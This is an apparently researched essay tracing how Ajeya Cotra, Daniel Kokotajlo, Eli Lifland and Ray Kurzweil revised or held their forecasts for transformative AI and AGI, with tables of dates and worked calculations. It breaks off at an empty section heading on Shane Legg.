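Cotra listed seven reasons for moving earlier, roughly in order of importance, and the top four all came from further thought.

The first item on the list was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in AI research. Suppose human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist. If they first had AI systems that made their field progress ten times faster, they would need only one. An easier milestone would therefore lead quickly to nearly the same final target. One reader objected that computing power limits AI research more than human labour does, in which case automating the labour would save much less time.

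The lower bar also changed her view of horizon length. She had expected transformative AI to need to learn new skills efficiently, and thought developers would have to train that ability over long horizons. This had raised her median horizon to several hours. An AI that writes code for AI experiments may not need the ability, because its tasks resemble its training data and it can check its results quickly. She hadn't seen evidence that efficient learning had come to require little compute to train, but she now thought the first transformative systems could do without it.

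Her third reason, which followed from this, was that she added a separate anchor for the possibility that developers could reach transformative AI by scaling language models up to about the size of a brain. Her old short-horizon anchor had assumed an average horizon of about 32 seconds, whereas a language model's is about one second.

The fourth reason was feedback from investment. In 2020 Cotra had extended past trends in hardware and algorithms without asking what drove them. If AI products make money, companies will put more into research and progress will be faster than the trend. Early AI systems may also do some of the research. Her 2020 report had mentioned including this feedback as a possible improvement to the model, so she knew about the gap, and anyone who thought it through would probably have concluded that filling it would make the date earlier.

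Two of Cotra's reasons were new information. Deep learning had kept improving with scale and hadn't hit a wall. She counted this as a modest update, which fits her model, since it had already given an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computation. If she had become certain of this, and all her probability for 2036 had depended on it, that probability would have risen only from 15% to about 19%. The defence that a forecaster expected a wall and didn't meet one therefore explains very little of the rise to 35%.

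AI had also improved faster on several benchmarks than forecasters had predicted. Cotra was unsure how much weight to give this and thought she might be giving it too little. Her method compared AI systems with brains and yielded almost no predictions about what they would be able to do the following year, so it was hard to use benchmark results to update her forecast. She joked about the problem by asking how well a mouse could code if breeders had selected mice for coding over millennia.

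Her last reason was that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or a little over nine. She had used an ageing chip as her reference, taken rental prices that large companies don't pay, and assumed that developers would get less out of each chip than they did. In the example above, where a developer pays $10 billion for 10^33 FLOP, correcting this brings the date forward from 2045 to about 2041. The effect would be smaller if spending were also rising.

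Cotra also had reasons to move her date later, though she considered them much weaker. She was surprised that companies hadn't turned language models into more useful products. She also cited DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla result, which showed that developers should train large models on more data than earlier research had suggested. Her method set the AI's size by comparison with the brain and then estimated how much data it needed, so more data meant more training compute. A reader objected that the result should move the date earlier, since DeepMind had found a way to train good models with less compute. Chinchilla implies an earlier date if the target is a given level of performance, and a later one if the target is a brain-sized model trained on the recommended amount of data. The reader's target seems more relevant, because nobody has to build a brain-sized model if a smaller one works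 as well.

Cotra wrote that she would "largely characterize these as updates made from thinking about things more" and from talking to people, with events playing a smaller part. The order of her list supports this. Most of what changed her mind between 2020 and 2022 was arguments she could in principle have made or heard in 2020, so surprising events do not explain most of this large revision.

### The biases she named

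Cotra thought her most important bias made her revise her forecast too slowly. The more she departed from her 2020 forecast, the less reasonable she would look for having made it. If she kept some of it and it proved right, she would get the credit. She suspected she was making this calculation unconsciously.

She also saw pressures toward earlier dates. Most of her friends and colleagues already felt intuitively that transformative AI was close. She and they had devoted their careers to AI risk, and an earlier date made that choice look better. For two years people had told her that her dates were too late, and hardly anyone had told her they were too early, although most economists and AI researchers would have said so. She noticed that she wasn't very curious about their objections. She spent most of her time imagining worlds where AI develops fast and almost none imagining slow ones.

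These pressures should produce different patterns of revisions. Someone protecting an old forecast will revise it in small steps, usually in the same direction. Someone drifting towards their friends' view will also move steadily in one direction, but should stop on reaching it. In 2022 Cotra thought her forecast might have reached roughly the median of the people she spent most time with, or might still be later than theirs. Her revisions up to then are consistent with either explanation.

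### What went wrong in the model

In 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post-mortem of the 2020 model. He thought the model's structure had held up remarkably well, because AI had improved mainly through more computation, and better algorithms had acted much like a multiplier on that computation. He also thought that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized AI with a horizon of hours to days, would barely have changed the result, because the strange anchors at the high and low ends roughly cancelled out.

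The error was to underestimate the growth of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Alexander calculated that Cotra had forecast growth of 3.6 times a year, while actual growth was 10.7 times. The forecast had algorithms becoming 30% more efficient each year, but they became three times as efficient. That accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from physical computation, which grew about 3.6 times a year against an implied forecast of about 2.8. Epoch AI's own research supports the figure for algorithms. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a threefold yearly fall in the cost of developing a model, thanks to better training techniques and data.

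Cotra had admitted in 2020 that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, a system from 2012, with 44 times less computation. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year.

Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI than for narrow tasks like image recognition, because researchers could work directly on those tasks but not on an AI that nobody had yet built. Later research suggested adjusting in the opposite direction, because gains come faster at the frontier, where many improvements remain to be found, than on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of them.

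Alexander described the distance to AGI in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year would cover that distance in about 22 years (ln 10^12 ÷ ln 3.6 = 27.6 ÷ 1.28).

| Assumption about effective compute | Growth per year | Years to grow 10^12-fold | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 forecast | 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| The same, with the image-recognition trend left unadjusted | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
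| The same, with actual algorithmic progress | 8.3 times | 13 | 2033 |
| Actual growth in both algorithms and computation | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone moves Cotra's forecast almost nine years earlier, while correcting everything else moves it little more than one year earlier. About four of the nine years come from her decision to assume slower progress than her source reported. The other five come from the source's own estimate, and she could have avoided them only by distrusting the best study available.

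The table is a better guide to the size of the error than to any actual forecast. Cotra's median was around 2050 rather than 2042 because, in her model, spending growth slowed long before training compute reached the required level. Growth of 10.7 times a year might also end before 2032, since developers would eventually have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on each new generation of systems.

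Alexander took his growth figures from John Crox's *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (2025). Crox had put Epoch AI's newer data into a successor to Cotra's model that Tom Davidson built in 2023 to include AI speeding up AI research. Crox reports a wider gap than Alexander does, with actual growth of about 12 times a year compared with about 2.5 in Davidson's original settings. Alexander also reports that the model gives AGI in 2030 with the newer data, which suggests that growth rates explain the whole delay.

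In Crox's breakdown, the newer growth figures alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also cut the computation required from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. He based that cut on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he called it the more debatable of his two changes. Underestimated growth therefore explains only about half of the shift in Davidson's model. The estimate of required computation, which the biological anchors were supposed to supply, may also have been far too high.

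The growth rates were also where Cotra allowed for the least uncertainty. She spread the requirement over more than ten orders of magnitude but used a single path for each trend. Alexander, following an earlier reviewer, thought proper ranges for the trends would have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress and given early dates more probability. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

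A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure may have determined in advance which date would sound reasonable, and that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else to keep that date. The commenter cited her statement that the 2022 changes came mostly from thinking and talking. Her arguments could have led her to an earlier or a later date, but they moved her in the same direction as the people around her.

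Alexander answered that Cotra had little room to adjust her forecast, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. The reader replied that her 2022 update had found several other ways to shorten the forecast without directly raising her estimate of algorithmic progress. The reader is right that she had room, since changing the horizon length alone could move the forecast by years. But this is weak evidence that she was biased, and both of them recognised that the charge is very hard to disprove. Cotra also revised her forecast before ChatGPT appeared, so she wasn't following the much larger shift in opinion that came with it.

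The post-mortem explains why her next surprise was in the same direction. In 2022, Cotra left her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress unchanged, except that she expected investment to speed it up. A forecaster who fixes other parts of a model but keeps a growth rate that is too low will find AI progress faster than expected every year.

### Her forecasts since 2022

In a November 2023 discussion, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil each gave a median for when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo said four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. Cotra's answer put her median at about 2036, four years earlier than the median she had given in 2022 for transformative AI. She had argued that automating AI research would be enough for transformative AI, so the new milestone was probably harder to reach, and her view may have shifted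 by more than four years.

By early 2025 she had shortened her dates substantially, this time mainly because of new evidence. Around the time of the 2023 discussion, she had started a programme at Open Philanthropy to fund tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The tests contained tasks that take an expert 15 minutes to a few hours. She expected AI to be halfway to mastering them by the end of 2024, and to master them around 2026. Instead it was on course to master them in early 2025, about twice as fast as she had guessed.

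Readers disputed some of this evidence. One noted that on a set of hacking problems Cotra had cited, most models failed almost every task that took people more than 40 minutes. Others replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams and that an ordinary expert would need much longer.

Cotra had also been surprised by how slowly AI assistants improved. She had expected to have one by then that could book flights and do simple shopping well enough for her to use, but none could. She told Kokotajlo that if she had seen such assistants as well as the fast progress on tests, her dates would have matched his. Her forecast therefore moved less than it would have on the test results alone.

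She said she now deferred heavily to people with more practical experience of AI, especially Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and engineers there and at METR. Greenblatt was forecasting when AI would help an AI company's research as much as if its staff worked ten times faster. He gave this a 25% chance by January 2027 and 50% by January 2030. Cotra put her 25% date about a year later than his and her 50% date one to two years later, which gives 2028 and 2031–2032. Her revision reflects both new evidence and trust in other forecasters, so it shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation of their dates.

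In an interview recorded on 20 October 2025, Cotra said she expected AI in the early 2030s to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*). That level of ability is close to the AI Futures Project's definition of AGI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2036, median about 2050 |
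| August 2022 | Transformative AI, by way of automated AI research | 35% by 2036, median about 2040 |
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | Median about 2036 |
| Early 2025 | AI worth a tenfold speed-up of an AI company's research staff | 25% by about 2028, median 2031–2032 |
| October 2025 | AI better than the best experts at any remote computer task | Early 2030s |

The milestone changes in almost every row, so the fall of nearly 20 years isn't a clean measure of how much her views changed. The early 2025 forecast needs the most care because its milestone is much weaker than transformative AI. One participant in a discussion of her revision guessed that the stronger milestone would add about two years to their own median. Adding two years to Cotra's forecast would put it at about 2033 or 2034, still far from 2050. The choice of milestone also matters less on her recent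 views, because in the 80,000 Hours interview she thought that perhaps 12 months would separate the automation of AI research from superintelligence beyond human control.

The 2020 model gave about a 9% chance by 2031 and 11% by 2032. By the p/q bound, a forecaster who believed those figures should have put the chance of ever having a median that early at about one in five at most. For a median of 2033 or 2034, the limit is closer to one in four. Cotra's revisions as a whole were therefore unlikely under her own model, but not unlikely enough to rule out bad luck.

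Adjusted for the difference in milestones, Cotra's dates barely moved during 2025. But the October interview came before she admitted in 2026 that she had underestimated AI capabilities again, and before METR reported how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.

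## The revisions of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their dates more often than Cotra, and since 2025 they have moved them both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project published the history of both men's forecasts up to January 2026, and the table adds the project's three updates since then. The medians are for AGI unless the entry names another milestone.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median | Stated reason | Origin of the figure |
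|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2018 | About 2070 | None | Inferred later from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| | Early 2020 | About 2050 | None | Inferred later from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| | November 2020 | 2030 | None | Published then, for a "point of no return" |
| | August 2021 | 2029 | None | Recalled later |
| | December 2022 | 2027 | Joined OpenAI | Reconstructed; he published 2027 in November 2023 |
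| | February 2025 | 2028 | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument | Published then |
| | August 2025 | End of 2029 | Agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's reading of 2025 | Published then |
| | November 2025 | About 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* | Published then |
| | January 2026 | December 2030 | None | Published then |
| | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in agentic coding | Published then, as a shift of about 1.5 years |
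| | August 2026 | November 2027 for AC | New forecasting methods | Published then |
| | November 2026 | Team range: 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic | Published then |
| Lifland | 2021 | 2060 | Similar to Karnofsky's dates | Recalled later |
| | July 2022 | 2050 | Fast progress on two benchmarks | Published then |
| | January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4 and Cotra's update | Private survey |
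| | Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who had earlier dates | Recalled later |
| | December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of his model; RE-Bench scores | Recalled later |
| | April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model | Recalled later, from a forecast for coding |
| | July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; "downlift" | Recalled later |
| | November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model | Published then |
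| | January 2026 | January 2035 | The model, with his adjustments | Published then |
| | April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in agentic coding | Published then, as a shift of about 1.5 years |
| | August 2026 | January 2030 for AC | New forecasting methods | Published then |
| | November 2026 | Team range: 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic | Published then |

### How reliable the record is

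The only change Kokotajlo published between 2018 and early 2020 was a rise from 30% to 40% in his probability of human-level AI by 2040, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The apparent 20-year fall in his median over the same period is larger than this evidence supports, because it also relies on guesses about the rest of his forecast.

The next 20-year fall, to 2030, is the difference between one of those guesses and a forecast of a different event. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the world would reach a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change how things turn out. That point could come before AGI, so his AGI median may have been later than 2030. Most of the fall is probably real, though, because he later recalled that his AGI median in August 2021 was about 2029.

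For Lifland's four revisions from mid-2024 to July 2025, the published history quotes nothing he wrote at the time, and he says he forgets why he made one of them. People tend to remember a change of mind as tidier than it was, so his explanations for this period deserve less trust than the forecasts themselves.

Some small revisions may also be artefacts of rounding. When a forecaster named only a year, Lifland plotted the median at the middle of that year. He therefore plotted his own November 2025 forecast of "2035" half a year later than his January 2026 forecast of "January 2035", though he may not have changed his mind. Kokotajlo's move from "around 2030" to December 2030 could be a similar artefact. When only years are given, a move from 2027 to 2028 could mean a change of a few days or of nearly two years.

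The forecasts since August 2026 are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Only some of the team had clearly been assuming this before, so no single correction makes the earlier dates comparable with the later ones.

### Kokotajlo's fall to 2027

The published history doesn't explain why Kokotajlo's median fell so far in 2020. He reworked Cotra's spreadsheet with his own inputs that year, which may account for part of the drop.

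The history attributes Kokotajlo's next large revision, from 2029 to 2027, to joining OpenAI, but the account is unclear. Lifland's note says he joined in late 2022. Kokotajlo, in a statement quoted just above that note, says he joined in early 2022 with a median of 2029, and that things then went mostly as he expected. If they did, events alone should not have moved his median two years earlier. He might have learned something from the company's unpublished work, absorbed his colleagues' views, or had more time to think. An outsider could have predicted the effect of the last two but not the first, and the record doesn't show which of them changed his median.

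His median then stayed at 2027 for more than two years. Keeping a median fixed while years pass without AGI requires revising one's beliefs toward earlier AGI. Suppose that at the end of 2022 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, including a 10% chance that it would arrive in 2023 or 2024. Once those two years had passed without AGI, the same beliefs would give a 40/90, or 44%, chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and his median would have moved past that year. To keep it at 2027, he needed evidence that raised the chance back to 50%.

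### Lifland's approach from the other side

In 2021 Lifland discounted the opinions of people who worked on AI safety. He thought the field attracted people who already expected AGI soon, so he treated their agreement as weak evidence. By mid-2024, spending time around such people had helped to move his median from 2038 to 2035, though the selection effect he had worried about remained. Unless he had a new reason to trust those people, he either gave their views too little weight in 2021 or too much in 2024.

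His revision in July 2022 was better supported. He had badly underestimated progress on both MATH and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and he raised his chance of transformative AI by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%. That moved the odds from roughly 1:9 to 1:4, an increase of at most slightly more than double. Two large surprises on benchmarks can easily justify that, even though his median date moved ten years earlier.

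By the end of 2024, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were building a model. Its "benchmarks and gaps" version first estimated when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then added time for AI to gain the other abilities a programmer's whole job requires, such as working in large codebases or on projects that take months.

This model brought the two forecasters' medians closer together. Lifland moved his from 2035 to 2032 because of the model's early results and RE-Bench scores that were higher than he would have guessed. Kokotajlo came to believe that the gaps would take longer to cross and moved his from 2027 to 2028. By April 2025 the difference between their medians had shrunk from eight years to three.

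Neither revision came from modeling alone, however. When Kokotajlo announced his, he added that the argument probably convinced him because events such as "the pretraining slowdown" had shaped his intuitions. He was referring to slower progress from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. Disappointing news may have made him receptive to an argument he would have rejected a year earlier.

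Lifland also departed from the model's answer. Its two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder. He chose 2030 because the model might be missing something and other approaches pointed to later dates. He then added a year to get from coding to AGI, for a final date of 2031.

### Why both moved later in 2025

In July 2025, Lifland moved his median to 2033 after correcting flaws that an outside critic had found in his model. He also cited evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI tools were slowing some programmers down.

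In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt, the Redwood Research forecaster on whom Cotra also relied. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes with 50% reliability. He had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by then through a large expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but that didn't happen. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record.

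AI was therefore improving about 50% faster than its historical rate when Kokotajlo moved his date later. These facts are consistent because someone who gives AGI a 50% chance within three years already expects rapid progress, possibly with sudden jumps, and has to move their date later if progress is fast but slower than they expected. The same data could have led someone with a median of 2060 to move it much earlier.

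Lifland's next revision, from 2033 to 2035, followed early results from the AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025. The new model forecast coding automation mainly from METR's time horizon. It then simulated how automated coding and later automated research would speed up further progress, a phase the group calls takeoff.

About half of the delay in Lifland's AGI forecast between April 2025 and January 2026 came from a longer expected takeoff, the period between automating coding and reaching AGI. In April he expected a superhuman coder in 2030 and AGI a year later. In January he expected the Automated Coder in early 2032 and AGI almost three years after that, in January 2035. His January forecast used a shorter takeoff than the model's, because the model left out automated chip research and wider automation of the economy. Without this and his other adjustments, the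 model's AGI date would have been about mid-2036.

Kokotajlo expected takeoff to last only about a year. His January medians were late 2029 for the Automated Coder and December 2030 for AGI. He and Lifland therefore disagreed by a little over two years about when the Automated Coder would arrive, and by almost two years about how long AGI would take after that.

From January 2024 to January 2026, Lifland's revisions came mostly from building models and from the people around him. He moved by three years partly because of other people's views, and by another two because of a new model. News about AI, namely RE-Bench and the downlift evidence, also played a part. Kokotajlo's 2025 revisions came more from what AI systems had and hadn't done, which colleagues helped him interpret. Because the forecasters relied on one another, these causes are hard to separate. Greenblatt also wrote that his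 own views "aren't that stable on reflection". In comments on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 post, he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland.

### How a most likely year became a median

Much of the public knows these revisions as a retreat from 2027, partly because the team kept that date in its scenario after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The team started its first draft in January 2024, when that median was 2027.

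A scenario written in stages can also date AGI too early, even if every stage is plausible. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs one period at a time, asking what would come next. Suppose AGI requires two steps, each with a 50% chance of taking one year, a 25% chance of taking two and a 25% chance of taking three. A writer who chooses the most likely length for each step will have AGI arrive in two years. But the most likely total is four years, with a probability of 31%, compared with 25% for two years, because several combinations of delays add up to four years, while a two-year total requires both steps to take one year.

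In early 2026, several newspapers, including the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror, mixed up modes and medians. Some also attributed the new model's output to Kokotajlo, although the website's default forecast used Lifland's settings. The group had stated this on the site, but acknowledged that it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. It later changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

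The default forecast also came from a single run with every input set to its median, which doesn't generally give the median of the model's forecast. Suppose AGI arrives once two independent problems are solved, and each has a 50% chance of being solved by 2030. A run with median inputs gives AGI in 2030, but the chance that both problems are solved by then is only 25%, so the median of many runs with varied inputs would be later.

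In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still said Kokotajlo had moved his median back seven years, from 2027 to 2034, nearly three times the actual change. His published forecasts include no AGI median of 2034, and by October he had been moving his forecasts earlier for months.

### The turn in April 2026

In the group's April update, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and Lifland each brought their AGI medians forward by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo had now reversed more than half of the lengthening in his timelines since April 2025, and Lifland somewhat less than half.

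A forecaster whose next surprise could go either way can reasonably expect to revise in both directions. But that expectation doesn't show that each revision was the right size, since someone who overreacts to every batch of results could state the same expectation.

The AI Futures Project reported two main changes to its inputs. Both forecasters had assumed the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-reliability time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

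A simple calculation shows roughly how much each change matters. Suppose the best AI can do one-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon required | Doublings needed | Months to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 69 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 50 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 11.0 | 44 |

In this example, the faster doubling time brings the date forward by 19 months, while the lower requirement brings it forward by only six. Kokotajlo's actual forecast came from a fuller model in which progress can accelerate, so these figures don't match his dates. But the faster trend probably mattered more than his change of mind about what an Automated Coder would need.

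The faster trend only partly reflected new AI progress. New models had continued the rapid growth seen since 2024, but METR had also revised its measurements, and the forecasters had reanalysed older data. Kokotajlo and Lifland could have done some of that analysis in January. Other evidence came from outside their forecasting model. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had also estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

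Some researchers at AI companies also expected automated AI research sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, and were standing by their predictions. The two men gave this a little weight. They argued that if nobody at the companies thought coding automation was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did had to count slightly in its favour.

### New methods in August

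By the summer, the group was less happy with time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers.

Their simple uplift forecast starts from the extra speed, or uplift minus one, and assumes it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

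log₂(19) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose the longer figure partly because he suspected that employees overestimated their gains and partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Using three and a half months in the same formula gives a date more than six months earlier, so his deference could have had as much effect as some of his published revisions.

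Kokotajlo's final median for the Automated Coder moved to November 2027, about seven months earlier than in April. It was earlier than the simple forecast's date because the full model included AI speeding up its own development. Lifland's median moved by about half a year, to January 2030. The group described the changes as slight. The two forecasters disagreed much more about the chance of a long delay than about the median. Lifland still gave a 10% chance to dates after October 2070, while Kokotajlo gave the same chance to dates after April 2030.

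Kokotajlo became more confident because the three methods gave him similar dates, and he had chosen the inputs for each without calculating the results. This gave some protection against choosing inputs to reach a date he favoured, but his general sense of how fast AI was moving influenced all three sets. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the forecasters might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

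Lifland chose a later date than the model's, to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. He had done the same in April 2025, when he picked 2030 for a superhuman coder over the model's December 2028. He now thought 2030 looked closer to right. Less than three months later, he forecast that a more demanding milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

### The November revision

That milestone was the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company has reached it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, he, Lifland and their co-authors all forecast that it would probably arrive during 2027.

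Lifland's change was even larger. His August forecast gave the easier Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. Linear interpolation gives roughly 20% by the end of 2027, and his probability of SAR by then should have been no higher. By the p/q bound, he should have seen at most about a 40% chance of ever raising that SAR probability above 50%, but he did so within three months.

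METR's report on Anthropic was the main cause of the revision. METR estimated that a combined score across many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the group compared this with *AI 2027* by adjusting its model to approximately follow the scenario's path. It found that AI would then provide a 1.7-fold speed-up in about April 2027. If the estimate for early November 2026 is right, this aspect of AI progress had gone from behind the scenario to five months ahead of it.

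The 1.7 figure is uncertain, however. METR's estimate of overall acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. If AI supplied 80% of the extra speed in each case, its contribution would range from about 1.1 to 2.5. Public data support the estimate of 1.9, but most of the evidence for the 80% is confidential. Tadepalli thinks that more computation for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. If AI caused only half of the extra speed, its contribution would be 1.45.

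The group used this evidence to estimate a date for SAR in several ways. Extrapolating recent improvement in research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Another method kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI was providing a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

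The February date is the least convincing of these. Few runs had reached such a speed-up by then, even with Kokotajlo's settings, so the method relies on the model's most unusual runs. If the observed acceleration means the model has the wrong structure, those runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. The forecast also became later when they required the surviving runs to match a much smaller speed-up in May. The case for 2027 is stronger because the simple extrapolation of research judgement reaches that year without assuming any further acceleration.

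Mowshowitz thought many of these updates were overdue, but he put the probability of SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50% and worried that some people were now overreacting. If they were, some of the November revision should reverse in 2027 even without bad news about AI.

The podcaster Patel (2026) published a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In it, Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027", but might come in 2028 or 2029. He also gave more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Introducing the episode, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". This overstates Kokotajlo's certainty, because he thought even the earlier step of automating AI research was only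 slightly more likely than not in 2027.

Erdil put the chance of such an explosion over the next three years at 10–20%. He doubted that automated researchers could keep making large improvements with a fixed supply of computation and little new real-world data. His median for full automation was 2040, whereas his answer about remote jobs in the November 2023 discussion with Cotra had implied a median of about 2063. The two milestones aren't identical, but Erdil's median appears to have moved about two decades earlier since then, while Kokotajlo's moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 and then most of the way back.

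## Forecasts that barely moved: Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg

Kokotajlo and Lifland have each given about a dozen dates in the past eight years. Ray Kurzweil has given the same year, 2029, since 1999, and Shane Legg has given even odds of AGI by 2028 since at least 2011. Many forecasters now expect AGI around those dates, so the two men may have known from the start what others needed many revisions to learn. But their dates would also have stayed the same if they had never reconsidered them. What each man expects to happen by his date has also changed more than the date itself.

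### Kurzweil's 2029

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil settled on 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). By then, he wrote, computers would routinely pass apparently valid versions of the test, though people would still argue about whether machines equalled human intelligence in all its variety.

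Kurzweil reached his date mainly by extrapolating the price of computation. He estimated that the brain performs about 20 million billion calculations a second, and expected a computer costing a few thousand dollars to match it by 2019. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he also predicted that researchers would have good models of how the brain works by the mid-2020s, which would supply the software. The book's better-known date, 2045, is for the "singularity", a later and much larger change. Cotra also started from the brain, but she estimated the computation needed to train an AI, which is far more than is needed to run one.

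Between the two books, Kurzweil bet on his date. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules he agreed with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Three judges each interview the machine and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and it has to rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people. Kapor bet that no machine would pass by 2029, and each man staked $10,000. The bet is the closest Kurzweil's record comes to a probability, because at even stakes it made financial sense for him only if he gave himself at least a 50% chance.

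In 2014 the organisers of a Turing test announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, but Kurzweil did not claim this as a success for his forecast. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, published a transcript of his conversation with it and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. He had predicted such claims in 1999, so he was not retreating from his earlier view.

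However, Kurzweil has come to expect more and more of AI by 2029. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps that date for the Turing test, but in a Guardian interview that June he also gave it for AGI, by which he meant AI that can do everything any human can do, and do it better. He allowed a few extra years for some skills, such as writing award-winning screenplays. In 1999 he had expected that people in 2029 would still be arguing about whether machines were our equals. Because the new target is much harder, keeping the date has in effect moved his forecast earlier.

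Even within the bet's terms, the odds depend on how hard the test is. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a Metaculus question about the wager, on which 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning as of October 2025. On a related question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median date was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds that an AI will pass that version before 2030.

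### Legg's 2028

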